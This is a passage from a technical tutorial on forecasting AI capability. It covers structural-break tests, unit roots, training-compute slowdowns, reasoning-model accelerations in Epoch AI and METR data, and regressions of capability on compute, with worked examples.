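yₜ = a + bt + jDₜ + s × max(t − τ, 0) + eₜ

where Dₜ is 0 up to the break and 1 after it. The coefficient j is a jump in level, after which growth continues at its old rate b. The coefficient s is a change of slope, after which growth is b + s. Smooth curvature has no date at all. A quadratic trend, a + bt + ct², speeds up a little in every period and keeps speeding up in the forecast.

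All these shapes fit the example better than a straight line does. The table gives each shape's residual sum of squares (RSS) and the growth rate it implies for the second quarter of 2026.

| Shape | RSS | Growth in Q2 2026, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 119 | 12.3 |
| One upward jump, in Q4 2024 | 77 | 9.3 |
| Quadratic curve | 67 | 19.3 |
| Bend at Q1 2024 | 25 | 15.3 |
| Separate lines up to and after Q1 2024 | 19 | 14.5 |

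In the jump model, 7 points of progress come from a single event, so growth on either side is slower. The quadratic has the fastest current growth, and its yearly rate rises by 4.3 points each year. The bend fits much better than either, although its date is uncertain. Moving the bend back one quarter lowers the RSS slightly, to 23, while moving it forward one quarter raises the RSS to 44.

### The Chow test

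The Chow test compares one regression for the whole series with separate regressions before and after a date that the analyst chose in advance. If RSS₀ comes from the single regression, RSS₁ and RSS₂ come from the two parts, and each regression has k coefficients, the statistic is

F = [(RSS₀ − RSS₁ − RSS₂) / k] / [(RSS₁ + RSS₂) / (n − 2k)]

The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient, and the denominator is the remaining variance. A large F means the split improves the fit by more than chance usually would.

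For the random walk with drift, the observations are the 13 quarterly steps and the only coefficient is their average. One average leaves an RSS of 57.0. Using separate averages for the four steps up to the first quarter of 2024 and the nine after it leaves 0.9 + 21.2 = 22.1. So

F = (57.0 − 22.1) / (22.1 / 11) = 17.3

With 1 and 11 degrees of freedom, the 5% threshold is 4.8, so the test firmly rejects constant growth.

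This result should be discounted somewhat. The test assumes that shocks have the same variance on both sides of the break, but the first four steps hardly vary. Three of them are zero because nobody had beaten GPT-4, yet the test treats them as independent observations of slow growth.

### Searching for the date

The threshold of 4.8 is also too low if the analyst chose the break date by looking at the data. Someone who tries ten dates and keeps the best has ten chances to get a large F. These chances overlap because neighbouring splits share most of their data, so the analyst can't just divide the 5% by ten.

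Andrews (1993) derived the distribution of the largest statistic over a range of dates. In a long series, searching the middle 70% of the dates raises the 5% threshold from 3.8 to about 8.7 for one coefficient, and from 3.0 to about 5.9 for two. The range leaves out both ends because a model can fit a segment of only two or three observations almost perfectly by chance.

In the example, F is largest, at 17.3, when the series is split after the first quarter of 2024. Splitting one quarter earlier gives about 11.5, one quarter later about 11.4, and two quarters later 2.2. The maximum is well above the threshold of 8.7, but that threshold is for long series and may be too low for 13 steps.

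Bai and Perron (1998) extended the method to several breaks. For each number of breaks, their procedure finds the dates that minimise the total RSS, subject to a minimum segment length. It then tests whether each additional break improves the fit enough. According to *On predictability of ultra short AR(1) sequences* (Dokuchaev and Hin, 2018), the procedure requires at least ten observations on either side of a break. The ECI example has 14 quarters and would need 20 to test for even one break.

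### How autocorrelation creates false breaks

The Chow test assumes independent errors. When errors are positively autocorrelated, a series stays above or below its trend for long stretches, and separate lines fitted to these stretches can follow the data closely. The test can then give a significant result even when the trend has not changed.

A Chow test can find a break in a random walk whose drift is constant. Fitting a straight line to n values of a random walk with shock variance σ² leaves an average RSS of σ²(n² − 4)/15. This is 12.8σ² for 14 values, and 1.4σ² + 5.1σ² = 6.5σ² for separate segments of five and nine values. Putting these averages into the Chow formula for a line, which has two coefficients, gives F = 4.8, above the 5% threshold of 4.1 for 2 and 10 degrees of freedom. The test would therefore typically find a false break here even at a date fixed in advance, and searching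 for the date would make one more likely.

The straight-line fit to the ECI gives an F of 27, which a random walk alone is unlikely to produce. But the steps may be autocorrelated. Their correlation of 0.54 would inflate the variance of an average by a factor of about (1 + 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or 3.3. Dividing the steps' F of 17.3 by this factor gives 5.2, which is below the threshold for a break date chosen by search.

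Measuring the steps against separate averages before and after the split reduces the correlation to 0.03. A model with both a break and momentum would therefore use two coefficients to describe largely the same pattern.

### How a break imitates a unit root

The reverse mistake, taking a change in trend for a unit root, is also common. Suppose a series always returns quickly to its trend, but the trend's slope changes once. If an analyst fits one straight line, it will be wrong on both sides of the change, and deviations from it will last for years. These deviations look like the effects of permanent shocks, so a Dickey-Fuller test tends not to reject a unit root. Perron (1989) showed that this happens even in very long series, so collecting more data does not solve the problem.

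Perron retested the American economic series that Nelson and Plosser had studied, allowing for a break at the 1929 crash, and most no longer appeared to have a unit root. Allowing for a break at the 1973 oil shock had the same effect on a separate series, quarterly American output since the Second World War. Critics objected that Perron had chosen those dates knowing what followed. Zivot and Andrews (1992) made the search for the date part of the test, which requires stronger evidence to reject a unit root. In a long series, the 5% threshold moves from −3.4 without a break to about −5.1 when both level and slope can change at an unknown date. Under this stricter test, the case against unit roots became weaker.

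In the ECI example, the residuals have an autocorrelation of 0.59 around a single line and 0.11 around two separate lines. The lower value is consistent with Perron's case, in which the series returns quickly to a broken trend. It is also consistent with a random walk, because lines fitted to segments of only five and nine quarters follow a random walk so closely that the residual autocorrelation is close to zero on average. The example therefore supports a change in growth but doesn't show whether shocks around the new trend fade.

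### The slowdown in training compute

Training compute data go back further than capability scores, and their trend breaks in the opposite direction. In a May 2024 study, Epoch AI fitted exponential trends from 2010 onwards to the training compute of models that ranked in the top 10 by compute when they were released. A single trend gave growth of 5.3-fold a year. Epoch AI then allowed the slope to change, with or without a jump, and searched for the break date that gave the lowest BIC. Each segment had to contain at least ten models so that a few points could not determine a growth rate.

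DeepMind's Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero affected the result. Both used very large amounts of compute for their time, mostly to simulate games. Epoch AI ran the analysis with and without them. In the table, the cross-validation error is the average squared error on models left out of the fit, with the single trend's error in parentheses.

| Sample | Type of break | Date | BIC improvement | Cross-validation error | Growth after the break, per year |
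|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AlphaGo | Bend | January 2018 | 38 | 0.63 (0.74) | 3.3-fold |
| With AlphaGo | Jump and new slope | June 2018 | 44 | 0.60 (0.74) | 4.4-fold |
| Without AlphaGo | Bend | January 2018 | 21 | 0.51 (0.53) | 4.2-fold |
| Without AlphaGo | Jump and new slope | August 2018 | 19 | 0.54 (0.53) | 4.8-fold |

An improvement of 10 in BIC is usually strong evidence, so every row supports a break around 2018. But removing two models roughly halves the improvement. Without those two, adding a break hardly changes how accurately the fit predicts left-out models, and the version with a jump does slightly worse than a single trend. The growth rate to use in a forecast is even less certain. Over three years, growth of 3.3-fold a year multiplies compute by 36, while 4.8-fold a year multiplies it by 111.

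BIC and the bootstrap also overstate the evidence for a break because they treat models as independent. The study resampled individual models 1,000 times, and the results favored a break for the top-10 models every time. But models from one developer share hardware, budgets and methods, as the two AlphaGo systems did. Resampling them one by one splits these groups and makes the result look more stable than it is. BIC's penalty for two extra coefficients in a sample of 150 models is about 10 points, so an improvement of 21 means that the better fit contributed 31. By a rough calculation, the improvement would fall to about 7 if the models carried only as much information as 75 independent ones.

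An earlier analysis, Lohn (2023), reached a similar conclusion with a different selection of models. Epoch AI reports that the paper selected models whose compute came within 10% of the previous record and found that growth slowed after about 2017. A trend with a bend had a BIC 32 points better than a single trend. The break therefore appears under both selection rules, but the two analyses are not independent because both used Epoch AI's data.

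Epoch AI tentatively suggests that developers could scale up quickly before 2018 because experiments were small compared with the compute available, but that beyond roughly 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to obtain. If so, the slowdown would be lasting. A forecaster who missed it would have overestimated later training compute. Training compute for frontier models released between 2010 and June 2020 grew 6.9-fold a year. Extending that rate from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP gives about 2.7 × 10²⁶ by December 2023, around five times Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra, the largest model at the time. Extending it at 4-fold a year gives 4 × 10²⁵, close to the estimate of 5 × 10²⁵.

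Language models had their own break in about June 2020. Until then, training compute for the top 10 language models by compute grew faster than for the field as a whole. It then caught up with that of the largest AI systems of any kind, and afterward grew 5.0-fold a year. Epoch AI's current dashboard also gives 5-fold annual growth for frontier language models since 2020. A trend fitted from 2020 onward therefore excludes the catch-up period.

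### The acceleration in capability

The main evidence of a break in the capability trend comes from a series of analyses by Epoch AI. The first used 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a record. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for a bend, excluding the first and last 10% of the dates, and found the best fit at 8 April 2024. Growth was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 afterwards.

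Adding the bend lowered AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0, which are modest differences for 17 data points. Under AICc, the improvement shrinks from 5.2 to 1.6 when the error variance is counted as a parameter. Even 1.6 probably overstates the evidence for the bend, because all three criteria penalize its date as one ordinary parameter, while searching over 5,000 dates improves the fit by more than an ordinary parameter would.

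Epoch AI also refitted the models to 2,000 resampled sets of records. The model with a bend had the lower AIC in 90% of them and the lower BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval for the growth rate was 6 to 11 points a year before the bend and 13 to 18 after it. The interval for the date of the bend ran from March 2023 to August 2024, so the estimate of 8 April is far less precise than a single day suggests. The whole interval lies before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

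A continuous line may simply place the bend too early. If the record jumped in September 2024, a line that cannot jump would have to start climbing before then to reach the higher scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, therefore compared a wider range of shapes. It fitted eight curves to four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. The candidates included

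- a straight line
- separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
- a line with at most one bend, with BIC deciding whether to include it
- five curves with growing slopes, from a gentle logarithmic acceleration to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

The comparison tested how well each curve forecast new data instead of how well it fit past data. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured the forecast errors over the following six months. It then added one observation, refitted the curve and repeated the test until the data ran out. A curve with many coefficients doesn't score better in this test just because it follows old data closely.

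Three of the four measures showed an acceleration, and the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models forecast them best. Reasoning models had a jump in level and a trend two to three times as fast. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data could not determine a precise growth rate. The ranking also rests on less than two years of history between June 2024 and the report's publication, enough for only three full, non-overlapping six-month periods. The analysts already knew about reasoning models when they chose the candidates, so the test could not show whether a forecaster in mid-2024 would have thought of the winning model.

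WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line forecast it best. Epoch AI offers one possible explanation: models get only five attempts to submit working code for each task and cannot use outside tools, a setting that recent training has not targeted. It also notes that the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can therefore train models by reinforcement learning. The break may be much smaller for work that is harder to check.

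In September 2026, Epoch AI revisited the ECI and again divided the records by model type instead of date. The 13 reasoning records rose 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the 10 non-reasoning records. The reasoning line was already almost 5 points higher on the day the first reasoning models came out, so the split combines a jump with a change in slope.

The rate of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models combines a slow year with a faster one. Their record rose by only 0.3 points in the 352 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 11.1 points in the following year, up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The second rate is not much below the 14 points a year for reasoning models. Progress therefore seems to have sped up in early 2024 even without reasoning, which favours a break by date. But no model set a record between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and a gap in releases could have produced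 the same pattern. Splitting by type also requires a judgement about what counts as reasoning, and Epoch AI classes every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

### The break in the running example

If we split the example after the first quarter of 2024, growth averages 1.1 points a year before the split and 15.3 points a year after it. The second average is based on nine steps and has a 95% interval of about 10 to 20 points a year.

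| Period | Steps | Total gain | Growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 to Q1 2024 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Q1 2024 to Q2 2026 | 9 | 34.4 | 15.3 |
| Q4 2024 to Q2 2026 | 6 | 18.6 | 12.4 |

The third row starts after the first reasoning models. The record gained 12.7 points in the third and fourth quarters of 2024, more than a third of the total gain after the break. Growth has since continued at 12.4 points a year, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 17. That is the better estimate if the gain in those two quarters was a one-off jump, but 15.3 is better if advances of that size are a normal part of the new period. One such episode is not enough to estimate how often they occur.

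The example's first segment is much slower than Epoch AI's, mainly because it starts later. Epoch AI's series began with Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021 with a score of 104.0. GPT-4 reached 125.8 15 months later, so the record rose about 17 points a year. It then barely rose for a year. A single line fitted through both periods gives 8.3 points a year. The example begins with GPT-4, so it includes only the second period.

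Growth was fast until March 2023, nearly zero for the next year, and fast again from 2024, so the slow year may have been the exception. A model with one bend fits a single trend to the first two periods, although their growth rates were very different. But the scores from 2021 and 2022 are very uncertain. The 90% interval for Gopher runs from 82 to 110, and four of the six records before the April 2024 bend date from before 2023. Epoch AI reports that leaving out the pre-2023 models does not substantially change its conclusions. The evidence that growth was faster after early 2024 is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular growth rate before then.

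### Starting dates as hidden breaks

Analysts often choose a starting date without testing for a break, which has much the same effect as assuming a break at that date. For example, in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 data, published in January 2026, the estimated doubling time depends heavily on which AI model the fit starts with.

| Start of fit | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
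| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

All three lines end with the same models. If growth sped up in 2024, the longer lines understate current growth because they average the old pace with the new one. The shortest line overstates it if the recent results come only from luck or the task suite. That line also has the fewest models, so one or two strong releases can change it a lot. A forecaster who quotes 89 days is assuming a break around the start of 2024, even if they haven't tested for one.

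*metr time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post on the same release, describes annual growth as rising from about 3-fold before 2024 to about 10-fold afterward. Growth of 10-fold a year means a doubling time of 110 days, which is longer than METR's figure for models since 2024. The post predicts that the faster pace will be temporary, because developers could increase reinforcement learning very quickly only while it used little compute. Once it takes up a sizeable share of spending, its growth must slow to that of total compute. The 2024 break would then soon be followed by a second break, toward slower growth.

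Some of the acceleration in METR's time horizons may come from the flat part of its scale that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. In the horizon data that Epoch AI published with its first break analysis, Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6 minutes in February 2024, and o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes in December. The best models therefore crossed most of the flat part in the year when the trend appeared to steepen. This would not explain the acceleration in the ECI, which uses a different scale, but it weakens the case that the two breaks independently confirm each other.

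### A possible break in late 2025

The newest evidence is METR's assessment of a single company, Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR had spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the ECI and included unreleased models. According to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, the scores rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate of the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one as 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

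Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3. It attributed roughly 80% of the speedup in October 2026 to the use of AI in research, with considerable uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If METR is right, a model that predicts capability from compute alone would have missed the change.

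Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's several reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline makes later growth look like an acceleration, as the quiet year after GPT-4 does in the ECI example.

The choice of models also affects the ratio, which fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR added models from other developers. Globaia reports METR's two possible explanations. If Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025, part of its later growth was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth for the field. If other developers had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, those models' scores were too high and 1.4 is too low.

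It is also unclear whether the change was a jump or a new slope. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could support a one-off jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Outsiders cannot refit the trend to check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The argument for a new slope therefore depends on unreleased models' scores and on METR's judgement.

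The public ECI shows no similar break up to June 2026. The example series rose 15.4 points a year from the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, and 15.1 points a year over the next three quarters. The 95% interval for the change in slope runs from about −12 to +11 points a year. A doubling of the slope would have added 15 points a year, so the public data are evidence against one. They are compatible with a slope 1.4 times as steep, which would have added only 6 points a year.

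More recent scores change this only slightly. Globaia's chart, which uses Epoch AI's November 2026 edition of the index, shows Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 points that month. Scores grew by 17.7 points a year between the scale's two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025), and by about 19 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2. Much of the recent gain came from a single jump in November, so the next few releases could change this comparison.

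The two indices may also measure different things. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps by itself, while Epoch AI's depends more on advanced mathematics. If so, faster progress in coding would raise Anthropic's scores first. A break in the ECI record in late 2025 is a reasonable scenario, but the public data do not yet justify making it the main forecast.

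### The cost of fitting an autoregression across a break

After a break, a forecaster can fit the model to only the few new observations or also include older ones that follow a different pattern. Dokuchaev and Hin simulated an extreme version of this problem, using AR(1) series of 4 to 6 values. In each series, the lag coefficient φ changed once, at a random date, and they forecast the next value. They simulated at least 100,000 series for each setting.

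Their standard method fitted one AR(1) to all the values and ignored the break. They compared it with an ideal forecast that used the true new coefficient, which nobody would know in practice. The table shows the typical forecast error (root mean squared error) when the old and new coefficients were both between 0 and 1.

| Values in the series | Ideal forecast | AR(1) fitted across the break | Extra error |
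|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 27% |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 18% |

The ideal error of 0.30 comes entirely from the next shock, and the rest of the error comes from not knowing the coefficient. Dokuchaev and Hin ran no simulations without a break, so their results don't show how much of the remaining error is due to the break and how much to having so few values. The simulated series also had no trend and no constant. A forecaster of AI capability would have to estimate the growth rate as well, which would add to the error.

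They also tested a smoothing filter, which combines past values using weights fixed in advance. Its error was about 0.35 for all three lengths, which was clearly lower than the fitted AR(1)'s with four values and about equal to it with six. But when φ changed from positive to negative, the filter's error rose to 0.49 and the fitted AR(1) was better at every length. So fixed weights help only when they suit the series. For AI capability, setting φ to 1 in a random walk with drift is a similar choice, because it leaves only the growth rate to estimate from the new data.

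### What to do with data from before a break

Older observations make an estimate of growth less variable but pull it towards the old rate. Suppose there are n₁ steps before the break and n₂ after it, each with shock variance σ², and that average growth changed by δ. Using only the new steps gives an average with variance σ²/n₂. Using all of them lowers the variance to σ²/(n₁ + n₂) but adds a bias of δn₁/(n₁ + n₂). Comparing the total squared errors shows that including the old steps helps only if

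|δ| < σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the two averages. A forecaster should therefore keep the old data only when the true change in growth is smaller than this standard error. The true change is unknown, so the rule works best when the estimated change is far from the standard error.

For the 2024 break in the ECI, the estimated change is 14.2 points a year and the limit is 3.4, so the estimate of current growth should exclude steps from before the second quarter of 2024. For a possible break in October 2025, the limit is 4.9 points a year. A doubling of growth would easily exceed that, but growth 1.4 times as fast, a change of about 6 points a year, would be close to it. A forecaster who believes in the smaller acceleration would do about as well using all the data since early 2024 as using only the three steps after October 2025.

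When the break date is uncertain, averaging forecasts from several starting dates is better than relying on the best-fitting one. Starting the ECI example in any quarter from the end of 2023 to the beginning of 2025 gives growth between 12.4 and 15.7 points a year. Pesaran and Timmermann (2007) developed methods that combine forecasts from different starting dates, with weights based on past accuracy. According to Dokuchaev and Hin, Pesaran and Timmermann tested these methods on series of 100 to 200 observations. With 14 observations, the weights would be mostly noise, so equal weights are safer.

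A break date chosen for reasons outside the series is preferable to one found by searching the data. September 2024 is one such date, because the release of the first reasoning models marked a known change in how developers train models. A forecaster can apply the ordinary Chow threshold to this date if they did not choose it by looking at the scores. If the only reason for choosing a date is that the trend line fits well with a break there, the higher threshold applies, and each segment should contain about ten observations.

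Data from before a break remain useful for judging the risk of another one. The steps since early 2024 have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, against 2.2 for the whole series, so discarding the older steps would make forecasts look more precise. But the ECI record has probably changed pace at least once in three and a half years, so the range of a three-year forecast should allow for another change in growth, in either direction, as well as for ordinary quarterly shocks.

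## Using training compute to predict capability

The models fitted so far forecast capability from the date and from its own past values. They give the same forecast whether training compute keeps growing 5-fold a year or stops growing altogether. A forecaster who expects compute growth to change needs compute in the equation. Let yₜ be a measure of capability, such as the ECI record or the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and let xₜ be the logarithm of training compute. The obvious regression is

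yₜ = c + φyₜ₋₁ + β₀xₜ + β₁xₜ₋₁ + dt + εₜ

where β₀ and β₁ measure the effects of current and previous compute. The time term stands in for everything else that improves: algorithms, data, and post-training, which is the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant.

### Six equations for six unknowns

The regression has five coefficients and an error variance. Only seven systems in Costa's audit have both the compute estimate and the METR horizon needed to fit it. The first has no predecessor, so there are six usable observations, and fitting the five coefficients leaves one degree of freedom to estimate the error variance. A 95% interval therefore extends 12.7 standard errors on either side of an estimate, compared with about 2 with a large sample.

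The seven systems are also a poor sample. Costa describes them as historically clustered and notes that they were not chosen to cover different developers or designs. Systems from the same period tend to have similar algorithms and compute, so comparing them shows little about the effect of either. All seven are closed, and none is from 2026. Another 19 closed systems have a horizon but no compute estimate.

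Developers became more secretive about training compute in the same years that they turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The systems with known compute therefore come disproportionately from a time when larger training runs were the main way to improve models. A regression on these systems may overstate how much additional compute improves capability now, and a larger sample with the same skew would not fix this.

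Compute estimates can be far off. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) use about 4 × 10²⁷, ten times as much. They take missing figures for closed models from the website LifeArchitect.ai and acknowledge that these are very uncertain. At 5-fold growth a year, a tenfold difference equals 17 months of growth.

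### Why the data cannot separate compute from time

Suppose log compute follows a straight line with small deviations wₜ:

xₜ = h + gt + wₜ

Substituting this into the regression gives

β₀xₜ + β₁xₜ₋₁ + dt = constant + [(β₀ + β₁)g + d]t + β₀wₜ + β₁wₜ₋₁

If the deviations are zero, only the sum in square brackets affects the fit. A forecaster can raise the compute coefficients and lower d by the matching amount without changing any fitted value. This is a more extreme form of the multicollinearity in the two-lag model, and the variance inflation factor is infinite when compute grows exactly linearly on the log scale.

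For example, if ECI rises 14 points a year while compute grows 5-fold a year (0.7 on the log₁₀ scale), both models below fit that history perfectly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Points per tenfold increase in compute | 15 | 5 |
| Points a year from everything else | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Growth if compute rises 5-fold a year | 15 × 0.7 + 3.5 = 14 | 5 × 0.7 + 10.5 = 14 |
| Growth if compute rises 2-fold a year | 15 × 0.3 + 3.5 = 8 | 5 × 0.3 + 10.5 = 12 |
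| ECI after three years of 2-fold growth | 185 | 197 |

The last row starts from the running example's final value of 161.3. The models' forecasts differ by 12 points, or most of a year's progress at the old pace, and they differ only in the situation that led the forecaster to include compute.

Small deviations of compute from its trend line provide a little information about the compute coefficient. In a regression on compute and time alone, the standard error of that coefficient is σ/√(Σwₜ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the ECI errors and wₜ is the deviation of log₁₀ compute from its line in quarter t. If the deviations are typically 0.1, or about 26%, and σ is 2 points, then 14 quarters give a standard error of 2/(0.1 × √14), or 5.3 points per tenfold increase in compute. That is too large to reliably distinguish a coefficient of 5 from one of 15, even if the errors are independent.

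*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* regresses capability on log compute alone and finds a gain of 0.51 of its capability units per tenfold increase in compute. A regression that also includes the release date implies a gain of about 0.28. The paper warns that compute and algorithmic improvements are probably too correlated for such a regression to attribute progress to one or the other.

### A regression on two rising series

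The running example and the compute record overlap for 11 quarters, up to the third quarter of 2025, when the public compute data become too incomplete. The table shows three regressions without the lagged terms.

| Regression | ECI points per tenfold increase in compute | Usual standard error |
|---|---|---|
| ECI on log compute | 15.6 | 2.3 |
| ECI on log compute and time | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| Quarterly change in ECI on change in log compute | 0.5 | 2.7 |

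The first regression has an R² of 0.83, but it could be a spurious regression of the kind described earlier, since any two series that rise over the same period will give a high R². Adding time to the regression more than halves the estimate. The estimate almost disappears when the regression uses quarterly changes, because the two series did not move together from quarter to quarter. The compute record rose tenfold in the first quarter of 2025, when the ECI record rose by only 2.2 points. The ECI record's two largest increases came in late 2024, when the compute record rose 1.4-fold in one quarter and not at all in the next.

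These results do not show that compute is useless for predicting capability. The compute record and the score record usually belong to different models. For example, GPT-4.5 set the compute record but scored below o1, so the regression relates one model's score to another model's training run. Nearly all the information about compute also comes from a single jump.

Economists would ask whether the series are cointegrated. Two series are cointegrated if each has a unit root but some combination of them, such as yₜ − βxₜ, keeps returning to a fixed level. The regression in levels would then describe a lasting relationship, and the current gap between capability and the level implied by compute would help to predict the next step. An error correction model uses that gap directly:

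yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = a + α(yₜ₋₁ − βxₜ₋₁) + δ(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) + εₜ

A negative α means that capability grows more slowly when it is high for the amount of compute, and faster when it is low.

The simplest test, due to Engle and Granger, regresses one series on the other and applies a Dickey-Fuller test to the residuals. It needs a stricter threshold than usual because fitting β by least squares already makes the residuals small. For the 11 quarters, the statistic is −2.5 and the 5% threshold is about −4.0, so the test finds no cointegration. With so few quarters, it would probably find none even if the series were cointegrated.

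There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that compute and capability are cointegrated. If better algorithms arrive partly at random and raise capability permanently, yₜ − βxₜ drifts upward as they accumulate and has no fixed level to return to. The two series could be cointegrated only if algorithmic progress followed compute.

### Vector autoregression

A vector autoregression (VAR) regresses each series on the lags of both. It can represent feedback, for instance when a successful model attracts money for larger training runs. With two lags, the equations are

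yₜ = c₁ + a₁yₜ₋₁ + a₂yₜ₋₂ + b₁xₜ₋₁ + b₂xₜ₋₂ + ε₁ₜ

xₜ = c₂ + p₁yₜ₋₁ + p₂yₜ₋₂ + q₁xₜ₋₁ + q₂xₜ₋₂ + ε₂ₜ

That makes ten coefficients, plus two error variances and the covariance between the errors. Adding a time trend to each equation makes 12 coefficients. Without the trend, Costa's seven systems would leave five observations for the five coefficients in each equation, so the model would fit them exactly and give no estimate of its error. The 11 quarters would leave nine observations per equation, but many of them repeat an old compute record. Adding a third series with two lags, such as research spending, would raise the total from ten coefficients to 21.

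A VAR also forecasts compute from past compute, so it projects the old growth rate forward even if developers have announced smaller budgets. To account for those announcements, the forecaster would have to replace the compute equation with an outside forecast. That would leave only the capability equation, which has the same collinearity as before.

### Using many models from the same period

Models released at the same time differ widely in compute, which lets researchers separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. Mertens and colleagues regressed the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on log compute, with separate effects for three periods and for the main developers. MMLU-Pro is a broad multiple-choice test, and they converted its scores to log-odds, ln(score/(1 − score)), because a score cannot exceed 100%.

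A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, with a standard error of 0.19. Progress shared by all developers between the first and last periods had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The data allow separate estimates of these two effects because models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th.

However, the estimate comes mostly from models far below the frontier. Among the major developers' larger models, the coefficient was 0.47, compared with 1.10 among their smaller ones. A frontier forecast that used 0.79 could therefore overstate the effect of compute. Compute also predicts any single model's capability imprecisely. Even after accounting for period and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

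Mertens and colleagues also conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. That figure depends heavily on which models represent the frontier. They compare Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, between which compute grew almost 5,000-fold. But GPT-4 was already available when Llama 2 came out, and by Epoch AI's estimates, compute grew only 18-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. They attribute a gain of 2.9 log-odds points to added compute, which exceeds the total gain of 2.5 between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 because other factors partly offset it. Using Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5 with the same coefficient would lower the compute contribution to 2.1. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, compute remained the main source of frontier growth.

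Larger samples do not remove every bias. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much to scale after seeing how good their algorithms are. The note criticises *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used calendar time as a stand-in for algorithmic quality and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves roughly every eight months. Whitfill works out the bias for the amount of training data, and the same argument applies to compute. In large samples, the estimated coefficient approaches

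β × [1 + Cov(x, q) / Var(w)]

where q is the part of algorithmic quality that time does not capture, and w is again the deviation of x from its trend. For a given correlation between x and q, the bias grows as w shrinks. Collinearity therefore makes this bias worse as well as widening the standard errors, and collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it.

The bias can go either way. Developers with the best algorithms may also have the most data and compute, in which case the regression overstates the effect of scale and understates algorithmic progress. The opposite happens if a developer with better algorithms can outperform its rivals with a smaller run and sees no need to scale further. In Whitfill's simulations, true algorithmic progress was 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between scale and hidden quality produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced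 93%. These estimates depend on an assumed spread in quality, so they only illustrate how large the bias could be.

The regression also treats the effects of compute and time as additive, but some algorithms help more at larger scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They extrapolated such results to 2023 compute levels and attributed 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for, measured on a log scale, to two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

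If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the apparent progress over time came from growing compute and would slow if compute growth slowed. Model B in the earlier example would then overestimate progress during a compute slowdown. Their largest transformers had only 29 million parameters, so their figures for frontier models are extrapolated over a very long range. Testing the idea in a time-series regression would require a term for compute multiplied by time, which adds another collinear predictor.

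### Comparing sizes within a model family

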